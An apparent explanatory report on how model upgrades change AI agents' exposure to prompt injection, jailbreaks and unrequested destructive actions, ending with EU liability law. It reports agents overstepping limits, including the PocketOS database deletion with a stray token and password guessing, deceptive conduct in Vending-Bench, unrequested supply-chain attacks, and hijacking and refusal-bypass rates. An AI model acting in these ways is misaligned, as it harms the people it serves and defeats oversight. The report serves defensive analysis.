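These figures come from two cards, published with Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and Opus 5 in July. Comparing results across cards is risky because Anthropic changes its attacks and scenarios, but it seems reasonable here, since Opus 4.8 has identical results in both.

Opus 4.6, which many OpenClaw agents were still using in November, appears only in the February card, with a computer-use result of 17.8%. Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.0% in both the February and May cards, so the computer-use attacks also appear to match. If they do, each attack on a computer-use agent was about 33 times as likely to succeed against Opus 4.6 as against Opus 5. The test had only 14 scenarios, so the exact ratio means little, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

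Upgrading from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made agents easier to hijack. Hijacking attempts succeeded three times as often in coding and about fifteen times as often in computer use. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.8 was "somewhat less robust" in several agentic contexts.

Opus 4.8 was also more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 in two other tests. On Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 9.6% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 6.0% against Opus 4.7. Gray Swan also ran a one-week competition in which expert attackers targeted models across 12 scenarios without knowing which models they were. Opus 4.8 again ranked between Opus 4.7 and the weaker Sonnet 4.6.

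Opus 4.8 did better in the browser test, but the comparison favoured it because professional attackers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on the other models. The coding comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 may have a similar bias, because Anthropic tuned the attacker on earlier models. But Opus 5 also did better on Gray Swan's newer benchmark, where the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%, so the attacker's tuning is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

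Anthropic defended Opus 4.8 as a better overall trade-off because it was less likely to mistake harmless content for an injection. It also said that the model's additional safeguards closed the gap with Opus 4.7 in practice. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, questions the claim about safeguards because they are "a deployment-level patch".

Anthropic's results support the critic's objection. With safeguards on both models, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 2.09% of coding attempts and 5.11% of computer-use attempts, compared with 0.43% and 0.61% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 did better only in the browser, at 0.5% compared with 4.2% for Opus 4.7. The objection is even stronger for a third-party framework that doesn't include the safeguards.

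Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, 57 days after Opus 4.8. Between those releases, a coding or computer-use agent still on Opus 4.7 was better protected against prompt injection than one upgraded to Opus 4.8.

The same thing seems to have happened in Anthropic's Mythos line. Browser attacks succeeded in 5.9% of attempts against Mythos Preview (May card) and 29.7% against its successor, Mythos 5 (July card).

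A deployer's settings can matter as much as a single model upgrade. Turning off extended thinking raised the success rate of coding attacks on Opus 4.7 from 2.34% to 10.43%, which is higher than the rate for Opus 4.8 with thinking on. A framework that turns off extended thinking to save money or time could therefore cancel the benefit of a more resistant model. In the browser test, however, Opus 4.8 was more resistant with thinking off.

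### GPT and Gemini models

There is much less evidence for other companies' models. The best comparison is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK's AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. It has 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. The attacks try to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. The benchmark's 1,130 attacks were selected from a public competition because they worked well across different models.

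Anthropic published these results for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Moving from GPT-5.5 to Sol made almost no difference to the risk of hijacking, and moving to Luna would have more than doubled it. The consequences should be limited where OpenClaw uses Luna only as its utility model, but a deployer who replaced GPT-5.5 with Luna as the main model would have a newer agent that is easier to hijack than the old one.

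Success rates on this benchmark differed more between providers than between versions. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic replaced in July, had a success rate of 5.5%, about a quarter of Sol's. Anthropic published this comparison of its own products with a rival's, so independent confirmation would be valuable. However, the test conditions did not obviously favour Claude, because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some.

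Anthropic says the benchmark result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable with the rest, because competitors had attacked that model in the contest that produced the attacks.

After a customer moved an agent from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, both older OpenAI models, its resistance to prompt injection fell from 94% to 71% on tests by Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications. Zang reported the drop in *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, a post on Promptfoo's website, and people sometimes cite it as proof that upgrades can be dangerous. The attacks that got through were instructions hidden in retrieved documents. Zang attributes the drop to GPT-4.1 following instructions more literally, including ones it should ignore.

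That explanation is plausible, but the result is weak evidence about the two models in general, because it concerns one customer's agent and Zang doesn't give the number of tests. The percentages would fit a much larger test, but they would also fit one of only 17 cases, with one failure before the upgrade and five after it, a difference that could easily be chance. The customer fixed the problem with a filter on the model's output, tighter limits on tools and new instructions for GPT-4.1. The agent could therefore keep the newer model, but only after more work than changing the model name.

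### Refusing malicious users

Besides hidden instructions, a model has to deal with malicious users, such as someone who asks a coding agent to write malware. Anthropic measures how often its models refuse such requests, and newer versions haven't consistently refused more often.

| Upgrade | Harmful computer-use tasks refused | Malicious Claude Code requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | 86.08% to 99.38% | 63.06% to 79.34% |
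| Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | 89.29% to 81.70% | 91.15% to 95.08% |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 81.70% to 93.75% | 89.42% to 89.00% |

Each row comes from a different system card, so its figures are reliable only within that row. Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused 99.38% of harmful computer-use tasks in the February card but only 84.82% in the May card. The Claude Code tests in the first row also omitted the software's standard instructions, which the tests in the other rows included.

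Opus 4.8 refused more malicious coding requests than Opus 4.7 but fewer harmful computer-use tasks. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 more willing to start a task without considering what the user might be trying to do. For instance, it was more likely to treat a request to collect public data about people as a routine technical job.

Sonnet 5's results are also mixed. According to Anthropic, it refuses malicious Claude Code requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refuses more legitimate ones. It was slightly more likely to follow a harmful system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer or framework gives the model.

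Those standing instructions can affect refusals more than the model version does. For the February card, Anthropic repeated the Claude Code test with its usual system prompt and a reminder to consider whether each file was malicious. Sonnet 4.5 then refused 95.10% of malicious requests, a higher rate than Sonnet 4.6 had without them. A third-party framework doesn't automatically include Anthropic's instructions, so its refusal rate could be well below the published rate even on the latest model.

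One deployer's upgrade also does little to prevent this kind of misuse, because a malicious user can choose the most compliant model still on offer. The victim of a prompt injection, by contrast, depends on whichever model their agent calls. Upgrading the dental practice's agent protects the practice from hidden instructions in its mail, but doesn't stop a stranger from using Opus 4.6 to write malware.

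### Actions nobody asked for

An agent can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it and its user means well. In these cases, the evidence doesn't show that newer models are generally safer, and some upgrades have made agents less safe.

Sonnet 4.6 resisted injection much better than Sonnet 4.5, but it was also more inclined to exceed its instructions. The Decoder's *Anthropics Claude Sonnet 4.6 arrives with smarter search and coding skills* reported that the model had a significantly higher rate of "over eagerness" in graphical interfaces than all its predecessors. When a task was broken or impossible, it sometimes invented a workaround, and in some tests it wrote and sent emails based on information it had made up. A mail agent could therefore do damage similar to that of an injection attack without any attacker. Anthropic said, however, that a deployer could restrain this behaviour through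 the system prompt more easily than with Opus 4.6.

The testing company Andon Labs found a similar change in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a business. Sonnet 4.6 lied about competitors' prices and routinely promised "exclusive" status to three or more suppliers within days of each other, neither of which Sonnet 4.5 did.

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 took significantly fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Upgrading to Opus 4.8 therefore made an agent less likely to cause an accident, but it also made the agent easier to hijack. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was less reckless still, although it ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8. In one case, an early version of Opus 5 guessed passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service.

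The clearest example of a newer model doing more harm is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that AISI had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or services the target relies on. Nobody had requested an attack, and the targets were outside Astra's assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

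These percentages count completed attacks, so they combine a model's tendency to attack with its ability to succeed. Sol may have attempted attacks that it couldn't finish. The combined figure is still the relevant one for someone who runs an agent, since a failed attack usually does less damage. But the test used an unreleased version of Astra without its classifiers, so it doesn't show how often the public version would complete an attack. The result is a reason to give a more capable model tighter limits, but it doesn't establish that Sol is safer for ordinary work such as sorting mail.

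### When Anthropic sends requests to an older model

Anthropic treats a less capable model as the safer option for some requests. When Fable 5's safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, the company openly redirects the user to a less powerful model, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. For requests about building frontier AI models, Fable 5 at launch instead gave weaker answers without telling the user. Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and promised to make this safeguard visible too.

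Anthropic's revised system card for Fable 5 describes the replacement as a fallback to "an Opus model". That was probably Opus 4.8, which was 12 days old and the newest Opus model when Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Anthropic chose the fallback for its less dangerous skills, and the model's age had little to do with the choice.

Anthropic found that Opus 5 with a fallback to Opus 4.8 was slightly less aligned on some measures than Opus 5 alone, meaning it behaved less in line with the company's intentions. The company still believes the combination is safer overall, because Opus 4.8 is less capable of causing serious harm.

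As with the classifiers, this reasoning doesn't apply to prompt injection. When a conversation falls back to Opus 4.8, the measured success rate of prompt injection attacks in computer use rises from 0.54% to 7.14%. A deployer who sets up this fallback for an agent gains some protection against cyber misuse but loses some against hijacking.

### How far do tool permissions outweigh the version?

The type of work an agent does can affect its risk more than upgrading its model does. VentureBeat noted that Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a restricted coding environment, but that in a graphical interface, attackers got through in 78.6% of cases when they had 200 attempts. A deployer who keeps Opus 4.6 but gives it control of a whole desktop may add more risk than switching models could remove.

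Controls on what an agent may do can also make up for a weaker model. In the browser test, Anthropic ran its models with "auto mode", which combines probes on incoming content with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Attacks on the older Opus 4.8 then succeeded in 0.08% of attempts, compared with 3.70% for the newer Opus 5 without these protections.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, but that result is for Anthropic's own software with auto mode on. Without the safeguards, at least one attack succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios, so Opus 5 may still be vulnerable when called from another framework.

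Detecting attacks is less effective than blocking actions. In coding and computer use, Anthropic added only the probes, which detect attacks. Attacks on Opus 4.8 with probes still had success rates of 2.09% in coding and 5.11% in computer use, several times higher than on Opus 5 without them. Changing the model therefore helped more than adding the probes.

A simple calculation shows why permissions can have a larger effect than either. If an agent meets $n$ attacks with an average success rate of $p$, and each successful attack causes damage $D$, the expected damage is

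$$E = n \times p \times D$$

Unlike the earlier formula, this one doesn't require the attempts to be independent. A more resistant model lowers $p$, while tighter permissions lower $D$. Suppose the dental practice's agent meets 100 attacks, and each success would leak records worth £10,000. At Opus 4.6's computer-use rate of 17.8%, the expected loss is £178,000. Moving to Opus 5, with a rate of 0.54%, reduces it to £5,400. If the practice stays on Opus 4.6 but removes every means of sending data out, the expected loss from leaks is zero, whatever the value of $p$.

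The figures are only illustrative, because a mail agent differs from a computer-use test and real attacks vary widely. An upgrade can greatly reduce the risk, but some attacks will still succeed. Attackers can't abuse a permission that the framework reliably withholds. Zang recommends building agents on this principle, with the model proposing actions and the surrounding software deciding which to carry out. The measures include a list of approved tools, checks on every tool call, credentials with minimal access and human approval for high-risk actions such as payments.

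OpenClaw's advice to use the latest generation of model is sound as one layer of protection against injection, but removing permissions the agent doesn't need should come first. Often the agent needs the risky ones to do its job. If the dental practice wants its agent to answer patients without supervision, the agent has to read private messages and send email, and an attacker needs the same permissions. An approval prompt would help only if somebody reads each message before approving it. The choice of model matters most for agents like this one, which need broad access and work unattended.

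## What has happened in deployments that ran an older model?

Two cases from 2026 involve Claude Opus 4.6 after Anthropic had replaced it, and it isn't clear that a newer model would have prevented real harm in either. In August, testers got Opus 4.6 to write sexual content that Anthropic forbids. Newer Opus models reportedly resisted one of the methods, but the tests involved no agent and no victim. In April, a coding agent running Opus 4.6 deleted a company's live database. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 eight days earlier, but the newer model might well have done the same.

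Blaming a harm on an old model requires that a newer version was available, with a safeguard that would probably have prevented the harm. Knowing who acted afterwards also helps, because it shows which party could change something.

### Tests of sexual content

On 21 August 2026, the technology news site TechCrunch published tests of older Claude models. Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026), a French account of the findings, reports that Opus 4.6 complied with all ten direct requests for sexually explicit content. Anthropic's rules forbid erotic conversations and descriptions of explicit sexual acts.

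Ten requests is a small sample, but if Opus 4.6 complied with only 74% of such requests, it would comply with all ten only about 5% of the time ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). The true rate is therefore probably higher than 74%, at least for requests like the ones the testers chose.

An independent researcher in the UK had also found a technique for getting past refusals. It worked on Opus 4.6, Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5 and succeeded in five separate tests. In a differently designed scenario, the model refused at first but complied after the researcher used the technique. Versions from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 reportedly resisted it.

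This comparison between old and new models covers only the technique. Begeek gives no results for the ten direct requests on Opus 4.7 or later, so we don't know how often those models refuse direct requests. We also don't know whether they resist the technique because they were trained differently, which can't protect an agent pinned to Opus 4.6, or because of an extra classifier, which could.

### Were newer models available?

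The three models were in different positions when TechCrunch published its tests:

| Model | Status in August 2026 | Newer model in the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 3 | Retired in January, but still available to paying app users and by request on the API | Every later Opus model |
| Opus 4.6 | Available on the API | Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Available on the API | Apparently none until Haiku 5.5 in October |

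Anthropic kept Opus 3 available because many users and researchers valued it, and said it intended to grant requests for API access liberally. Anthropic described Opus 3 as its "most aligned model to date" when it came out in March 2024, but good behaviour at release evidently didn't protect the model from a technique someone used on it more than two years later.

Haiku 4.5 does not seem to have been superseded by August. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) dates Haiku 5.5 to October and compares it with Haiku 4.5. A deployer who needed a small, fast Claude model could have moved to a larger one but probably had no newer Haiku available. Haiku 5.5 is far harder to hijack than Haiku 4.5, but Anthropic's summary of its safety tests includes no result for sexual content.

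### How heavily did people use these models?

Begeek cites figures from the routing service OpenRouter showing that Opus 4.6 handled about 1.17 million requests and 46 billion tokens on one day in August. These figures exclude requests that customers sent directly to Anthropic or through other hosts. Haiku 4.5 reached 5 million requests and 39 billion tokens on its busiest day that month.

These figures work out to an average of about 39,000 tokens per request for Opus 4.6 and 7,800 for Haiku 4.5. A typical chat question is far shorter than 39,000 tokens, which is roughly the length of a short book. The high average for Opus 4.6 would fit agents, whose requests grow with each step, but people submitting long documents would also raise it.

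Opus 4.6 remained in use after Anthropic replaced it. On one day in February, around the model's release, OpenRouter showed about 22 billion tokens for it, nearly all of them input. On one day in August, four months after Opus 4.7 came out, the total was about twice as high. Two days are too few to establish a trend, and use around a launch may be unusually low.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic said that cases like these do not show equivalent weaknesses in much more dangerous areas, such as cybersecurity and biology, where it has separate safeguards. It had said in July that prohibited content ranges from benign to harmful, and that it sometimes responds to the least serious cases only with closer monitoring. It also cited its own 2025 research, in which sexual or romantic uses made up less than 0.1% of conversations.

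The argument about dangerous areas is convincing for biological weapons on Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released with ASL-3 protections. It is weaker for cybersecurity because the automatic cyber blocks may not cover Opus 4.6. Opus 3 predates the ASL-3 protections, but it is much less capable of helping with an attack.

The reply doesn't cover prompt injection, which an agent relies heavily on the model's own training to resist. A model's willingness to write erotica may have little to do with whether it would follow an injected instruction to forward someone's invoices, and the August tests measured only one of these behaviours.

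The 0.1% figure comes from research that Anthropic published before Opus 4.6 existed. It is reassuring about Claude's use as a whole but less so about particular applications, because the share could be much higher in an app that people use for role-play. SillyTavern, a program popular for conversations with fictional characters, was among the five applications with the most Opus 4.6 traffic on OpenRouter in November, but the traffic figures don't show what its users wrote.

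The researcher's main concern was that children and teenagers could get explicit content from these models. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, but it knows some are younger because they mention their age. In a 2025 Pew survey, 3% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used Claude. None of this shows that a child received sexual content from an older model, and the survey doesn't separate model versions.

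The researcher reported the problem through Anthropic's bug bounty programme and emailed its user safety team, but reportedly received only automatic replies. Opus 4.6 was still available as a legacy model on 7 November, 78 days after TechCrunch's article (Dubach, 2026). Anthropic doesn't retrain released models, but it could have added a filter in the meantime.

This weakness matters little for most agents, because few people ask a mail or coding agent for erotica. It matters more for a homework helper or companion app built on Opus 4.6, because the app's owner may assume the model enforces Anthropic's rules. Colorado recently adopted a law that requires operators of conversational AI to estimate users' ages and prevent sexually explicit output for anyone they know to be a minor. Begeek suggests that an easy workaround could make it harder for an operator to argue that it had taken every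 technically feasible measure.

### The PocketOS deletion

The second case did involve an agent in a third-party product. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported founder Jer Crane's account that the agent was Cursor running Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry names the same model but adds the word "reportedly".

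The deletion happened in five steps:

1. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a problem with a credential.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud company. Nobody had asked it to.
3. It found a Railway access token in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It used the token to send a single delete request for a volume that held the live database.
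5. Railway's API carried out the request immediately, without asking for confirmation, and the backups attached to the volume disappeared too.

PocketOS's customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some couldn't find the records of people who had arrived to collect a car. Crane began rebuilding the data from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

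### Would a newer model have prevented it?

Crane wrote that PocketOS had been running "the best model the industry sells", but Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 eight days earlier. It is unclear whether Cursor already offered it to PocketOS. Even if it did, a careful team could easily spend more than eight days testing a new model, so PocketOS is a poor example of a neglected agent.

Nobody attacked the agent, so Opus 4.7's better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. The problem was the model's readiness to take destructive steps that nobody had requested. Anthropic called Opus 4.7 "a modest improvement" on Opus 4.6 in its overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Axios reported that Opus 4.7 could double-check its own work, which might have helped an agent that acted on a guess.

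The bigger improvement came with Opus 4.8, which was less reckless, but PocketOS could not have used it because Anthropic released it on 28 May, 34 days after the deletion.

A rough formula shows what a lower rate means for a case like this. Suppose the older model would delete the volume in a share $p_{\text{old}}$ of such situations and the newer model in a smaller share $p_{\text{new}}$. If the newer model never deletes anything that the older one would have left alone, the chance that it would have prevented a deletion that did happen is

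$$1 - \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

To use invented rates, if Opus 4.6 made this mistake in 10 of 1,000 runs and Opus 4.7 made it in 8, switching would have had a 20% chance of saving the database. If a later model made it in only 3, the chance would be 70%. Measuring the real rates would require recreating the failed credential and the stray token, then running the same task many times with each model.

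Anthropic found that Mythos 5, a much newer model, still occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internals indicated that Mythos 5 represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. Crane said that PocketOS had written explicit safety rules into its project settings, but they didn't stop the deletion.

When Crane asked the agent what had happened, it wrote that it had guessed, acted without permission and failed to understand the command. Live Science cautioned that AI systems generate such statements from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. The agent's account fits the events, but it isn't reliable evidence of why the model acted as it did, let alone of what Opus 4.7 would have done.

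### What Railway changed

The most effective protections in this case were outside the model. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, describes two weaknesses in the company's own systems. Railway's API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same deletion. The token also gave access to everything in the account. Railway offers tokens limited to one project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious.

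| Change | Who could make it | Likely effect on the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to Opus 4.7 | PocketOS, if Cursor offered it | Perhaps a slightly lower chance that the agent tried |
| A token limited to the staging environment | PocketOS | Railway would probably have rejected the request |
| A 48-hour delay on deletions through the API | Railway | PocketOS could have reversed it |
| Off-site disaster backups | Railway, which already kept them | They protect the data even when a customer's own backups are gone |

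Within days, Railway applied the same 48-hour delay to API deletions and the deletion of backups, and promised to review how customers choose a token's level of access. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident, and Live Science was still waiting for comment from Anthropic.

Railway has an interest in showing that it fixed the problem, but its account is more credible because it admits faults in its own product. Its new delay applies to all its customers' agents, whichever model they call, and nobody has to edit a configuration, but a more careful model protects only the deployers who switch to it.

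The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion within 48 hours, and a business may still be offline until they do. It also covers only Railway. If the dental practice's agent emails patient records to the wrong address, no cloud company can recall the email.

### Why incidents are hard to link to a model's age

One accident can't show that older models cause more accidents. On 24 April, many agents were probably still running Opus 4.6 because Opus 4.7 was so new. If 90% of Cursor's Opus users were still on Opus 4.6 that day, about 90% of their accidents would involve it even if both models caused accidents at the same rate. A fair comparison needs the number of accidents for each model and the amount of comparable work each one did.

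The harms most likely to depend on a model's age may also be the hardest to notice. Benchmarks show the largest differences between old and new models on prompt injection, and a successful injection might leave only one extra message in a sent-mail folder. The owner may never connect that message with an instruction hidden in another email. PocketOS's loss, by contrast, was obvious because its customers couldn't find their bookings. Neither the PocketOS deletion nor the August tests involved prompt injection.

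Even when an owner notices the damage, the main model setting may not show which model caused it, because a fallback or an old conversation can use a different one. To find out, the owner would need a log of the model identifier for each request.

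## Who is responsible for updating the model?

None of the laws discussed below requires anyone to replace an AI model just because its developer has released a safer one. The deployer can usually switch models, and the provider can eventually force a switch by retiring the old one. The existing legal duties are more general, such as keeping personal data secure, and fall mostly on businesses that sell or use the agent. If a business breaches one of those duties, its choice of an old model can count against it.

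### What each party knows and can change

Anthropic knows how often test attacks succeed against each of its models, but it can't edit the configuration file of a dental practice that runs OpenClaw. The people at the practice who can edit the file may never have read a system card.

| Party | What it can change | What it is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | New models, classifiers, aliases, and retirement dates on its own service | Test results for old and new models, and which of its own accounts still call the old one |
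| Host | The models it offers, its own filters and its own retirement dates | Which of its customers call each model |
| Framework maintainers | Defaults, warnings and permission checks in new releases | How the framework behaves, but usually not who runs it or with which model |
| Deployer | The model setting, tools, permissions and approval rules | What the agent does, what data it can reach and what a mistake would cost |
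| End user | Sometimes the model for one conversation, and whether to approve an action | Odd behaviour, but often not the model's name |

A provider can find it harder to warn customers who use its model through a cloud host. If the practice calls Opus 4.6 through Amazon Bedrock, its account is with Amazon, so Anthropic may not have the practice's contact details.

Hosts can also keep a model running after its provider retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on its own API on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, withdrew one of its models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept serving it for another 338 days.

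### What terms and policies promise

Providers mostly promise stability. Anthropic promises to keep a model's weights unchanged and to give notice before retiring it, but these promises don't require it to tell customers that a newer model is harder to hijack, or to switch them to it.

Some providers' terms also limit who can check a model's safety. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broader rules against using the service to compete with them. Cohere's terms prohibit access "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". A firm that tests its own mail agent before an upgrade is unlikely to break a rule against competing with the provider, but Cohere's wording is broad enough to make an independent tester hesitate. Small deployers depend on independent testers because few could run thousands of attacks themselves.

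Under DigitalOcean's policy, customers are responsible for switching models. Before a model's retirement date, customers with a production agent have to replace the old model ID in their code with the new one, review their prompts and run tests.

Customers could misread that policy, because DigitalOcean, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, calls a model "deprecated" only once it has stopped working. DigitalOcean's recommended replacements can also be out of date. When DigitalOcean edited the policy on 22 April 2026, six days after the release of Opus 4.7, it still recommended Opus 4.6 as the replacement for Claude 3 Opus.

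OpenClaw warns users about old models more bluntly than either company does: "Do not use older/weaker/smaller tiers for tool-enabled agents or untrusted inboxes." It still leaves the choice of model to users.

According to VPN Central's *OpenClaw prompt injection risks can turn AI agents into data exfiltration tools*, the OpenClaw project tells operators to assume that injected content can manipulate the model. The project accepts a prompt injection report as a vulnerability only if the attack crosses a security boundary, such as a sandbox or a login check.

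A copy of OpenClaw's security policy also excludes reports that involve "Using OpenClaw in ways that the docs recommend not to". The maintainers could therefore reject a report about an old model that followed an instruction in an email, since their documentation advises against that set-up.

OpenClaw's maintainers take responsibility for the limits around the model. In May, GitHub (2026) published an advisory about a flaw in the check that stops a model from changing OpenClaw's saved settings. The flaw kept its "high" severity rating even though only an owner could reach it, because OpenClaw's security design doesn't treat the model as trustworthy. OpenClaw uses the common MIT licence, which provides the software "as is" and without a warranty.

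### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, uses the word "provider" more broadly than the AI industry does. Under the Act, a provider is anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the market under their own name. If a small firm builds an agent on OpenClaw and Claude and sells it under its own brand, the firm is the provider of the agent and Anthropic is the provider of the model inside it.

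Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep documentation up to date and give it to businesses that build the model into their own systems. The documentation must help them understand the model's capabilities and limits. The required contents include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its release date and the technical requirements for integrating it.

The list doesn't include a comparison with the next model. A business could argue that up-to-date documentation has to mention weaknesses that testers discover later, such as the one that let a stronger attacker break through Sonnet 4.6's previously perfect coding defences. That is a reasonable reading of the Act, but the requirement isn't explicit. Even on that reading, the provider would only have to describe the weakness and could leave the business on the old model.

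The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before that date comply. OpenAI plans to shut down the last snapshots of GPT-4o, one of these older models, in January 2027, before that deadline. Providers of free, open-weight models don't have to supply the documentation unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. These duties concern harm on a very large scale, far beyond a leak from one dental practice.

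A business that builds on someone else's model becomes the model's provider only if it modifies the model itself, which doesn't include pinning an old version or writing a prompt. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold for modification of one third of the computing power used for the original training, far more than a small firm would use for fine-tuning. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold leaves out many changes around the model, such as new classifiers or a different system prompt. They propose that providers log those changes publicly within a fixed period. Deployers would then know when the protection around a pinned model had changed, though the proposal wouldn't require them to switch models.

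The Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to manipulate their behaviour, which could include prompt injection. Other articles require risk management and monitoring after sale. But in 2026 the EU postponed the duties for these uses until 2 December 2027, so until then even a high-risk agent can run on an easily hijacked model without violating them.

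The delay makes no difference for an ordinary mail agent, because sorting a dental practice's messages isn't on the list of high-risk uses. That could change if the practice began using the agent to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes over the provider's duties, so the practice could become responsible for the agent's security.

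Article 111 of the EU AI Act could discourage upgrades. It exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The Act doesn't say whether replacing an agent's model counts as a significant design change. If it does, a business could avoid the new rules by keeping the old model.

### Liability for a missing safety update

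The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software, including cloud software, as a product.

The directive covers products first placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December" until it was corrected in May. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states had until 9 December to turn it into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

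Only natural persons can claim, and they have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between the two. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

#### A better model doesn't make the old one defective

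Under Article 7, a product isn't defective solely because a better one exists, expressly including an update or upgrade. Anthropic's release of Opus 4.7 therefore didn't make Opus 4.6 defective. A claimant would have to show that an agent running Opus 4.6 was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Published attack rates and OpenClaw's warning about untrusted inboxes could help prove this.

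A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that its product probably wasn't defective when it went on sale. Article 11 removes that defence if the defect comes from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe and the manufacturer had control over supplying them. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else.

Suppose a firm starts selling an agent in January 2027, and in March attackers discover a trick that works on the agent's model but not on its successor. If the firm could switch all its customers to the successor by changing one setting, it would struggle to defend itself by arguing that the product was safe in January. It would have a better defence if it had offered the successor as an update and a customer had refused to install it. The preamble also uses the example of an owner who doesn't install an update.

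The European Union also states in the preamble that the directive "does not impose any obligation to provide updates". A manufacturer that does not update a product does not violate the directive, but may have to pay compensation if someone gets hurt.

Whether a new model counts as an update to the old one is unsettled. A provider could say that Opus 5 is a different and better product, like a newer car, and that Article 7 protects anyone still selling Opus 4.6. An injured person could reply that the product is the agent, not the model, and that the seller keeps the agent safe by replacing the model. This reply seems stronger against a firm that sells a finished agent than against the provider, which had already made the newer model available to that firm.

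#### Who else could be liable?

The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, and an injured person can claim the full amount from either. The directive's definition of a component includes digital services that a product needs to work, which plausibly covers a model that an agent calls through an API. The provider would have a defence if the fault lay in the agent's design, for example because the firm let the agent send any file to any address.

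The model's age may also protect its provider. Anthropic first offered Opus 4.6 in February 2026, ten months before the directive's start date. If a court treats the model as a separate product, the new rules may not apply to it, even though they apply to an agent that a firm launches with it in January 2027. No court has had the chance to decide this.

A framework doesn't become responsible for a model just by letting users select it. Under the directive, a manufacturer controls a third party's component if it authorises or consents to its integration. Under the preamble, making integration technically possible or recommending certain brands isn't enough. OpenClaw's list of compatible models seems to fall into the first category. A firm that sells an agent with Opus 4.6 already configured, however, has clearly chosen that model.

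The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a firm builds such software into a product it sells, a person injured by a defect in the software can claim from the firm, but not from the volunteers who wrote it. The exclusion does not apply if the maintainers charge for the software, or if they supply it in exchange for personal data that they use for anything beyond improving its security, compatibility or interoperability.

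### The Cyber Resilience Act and security updates

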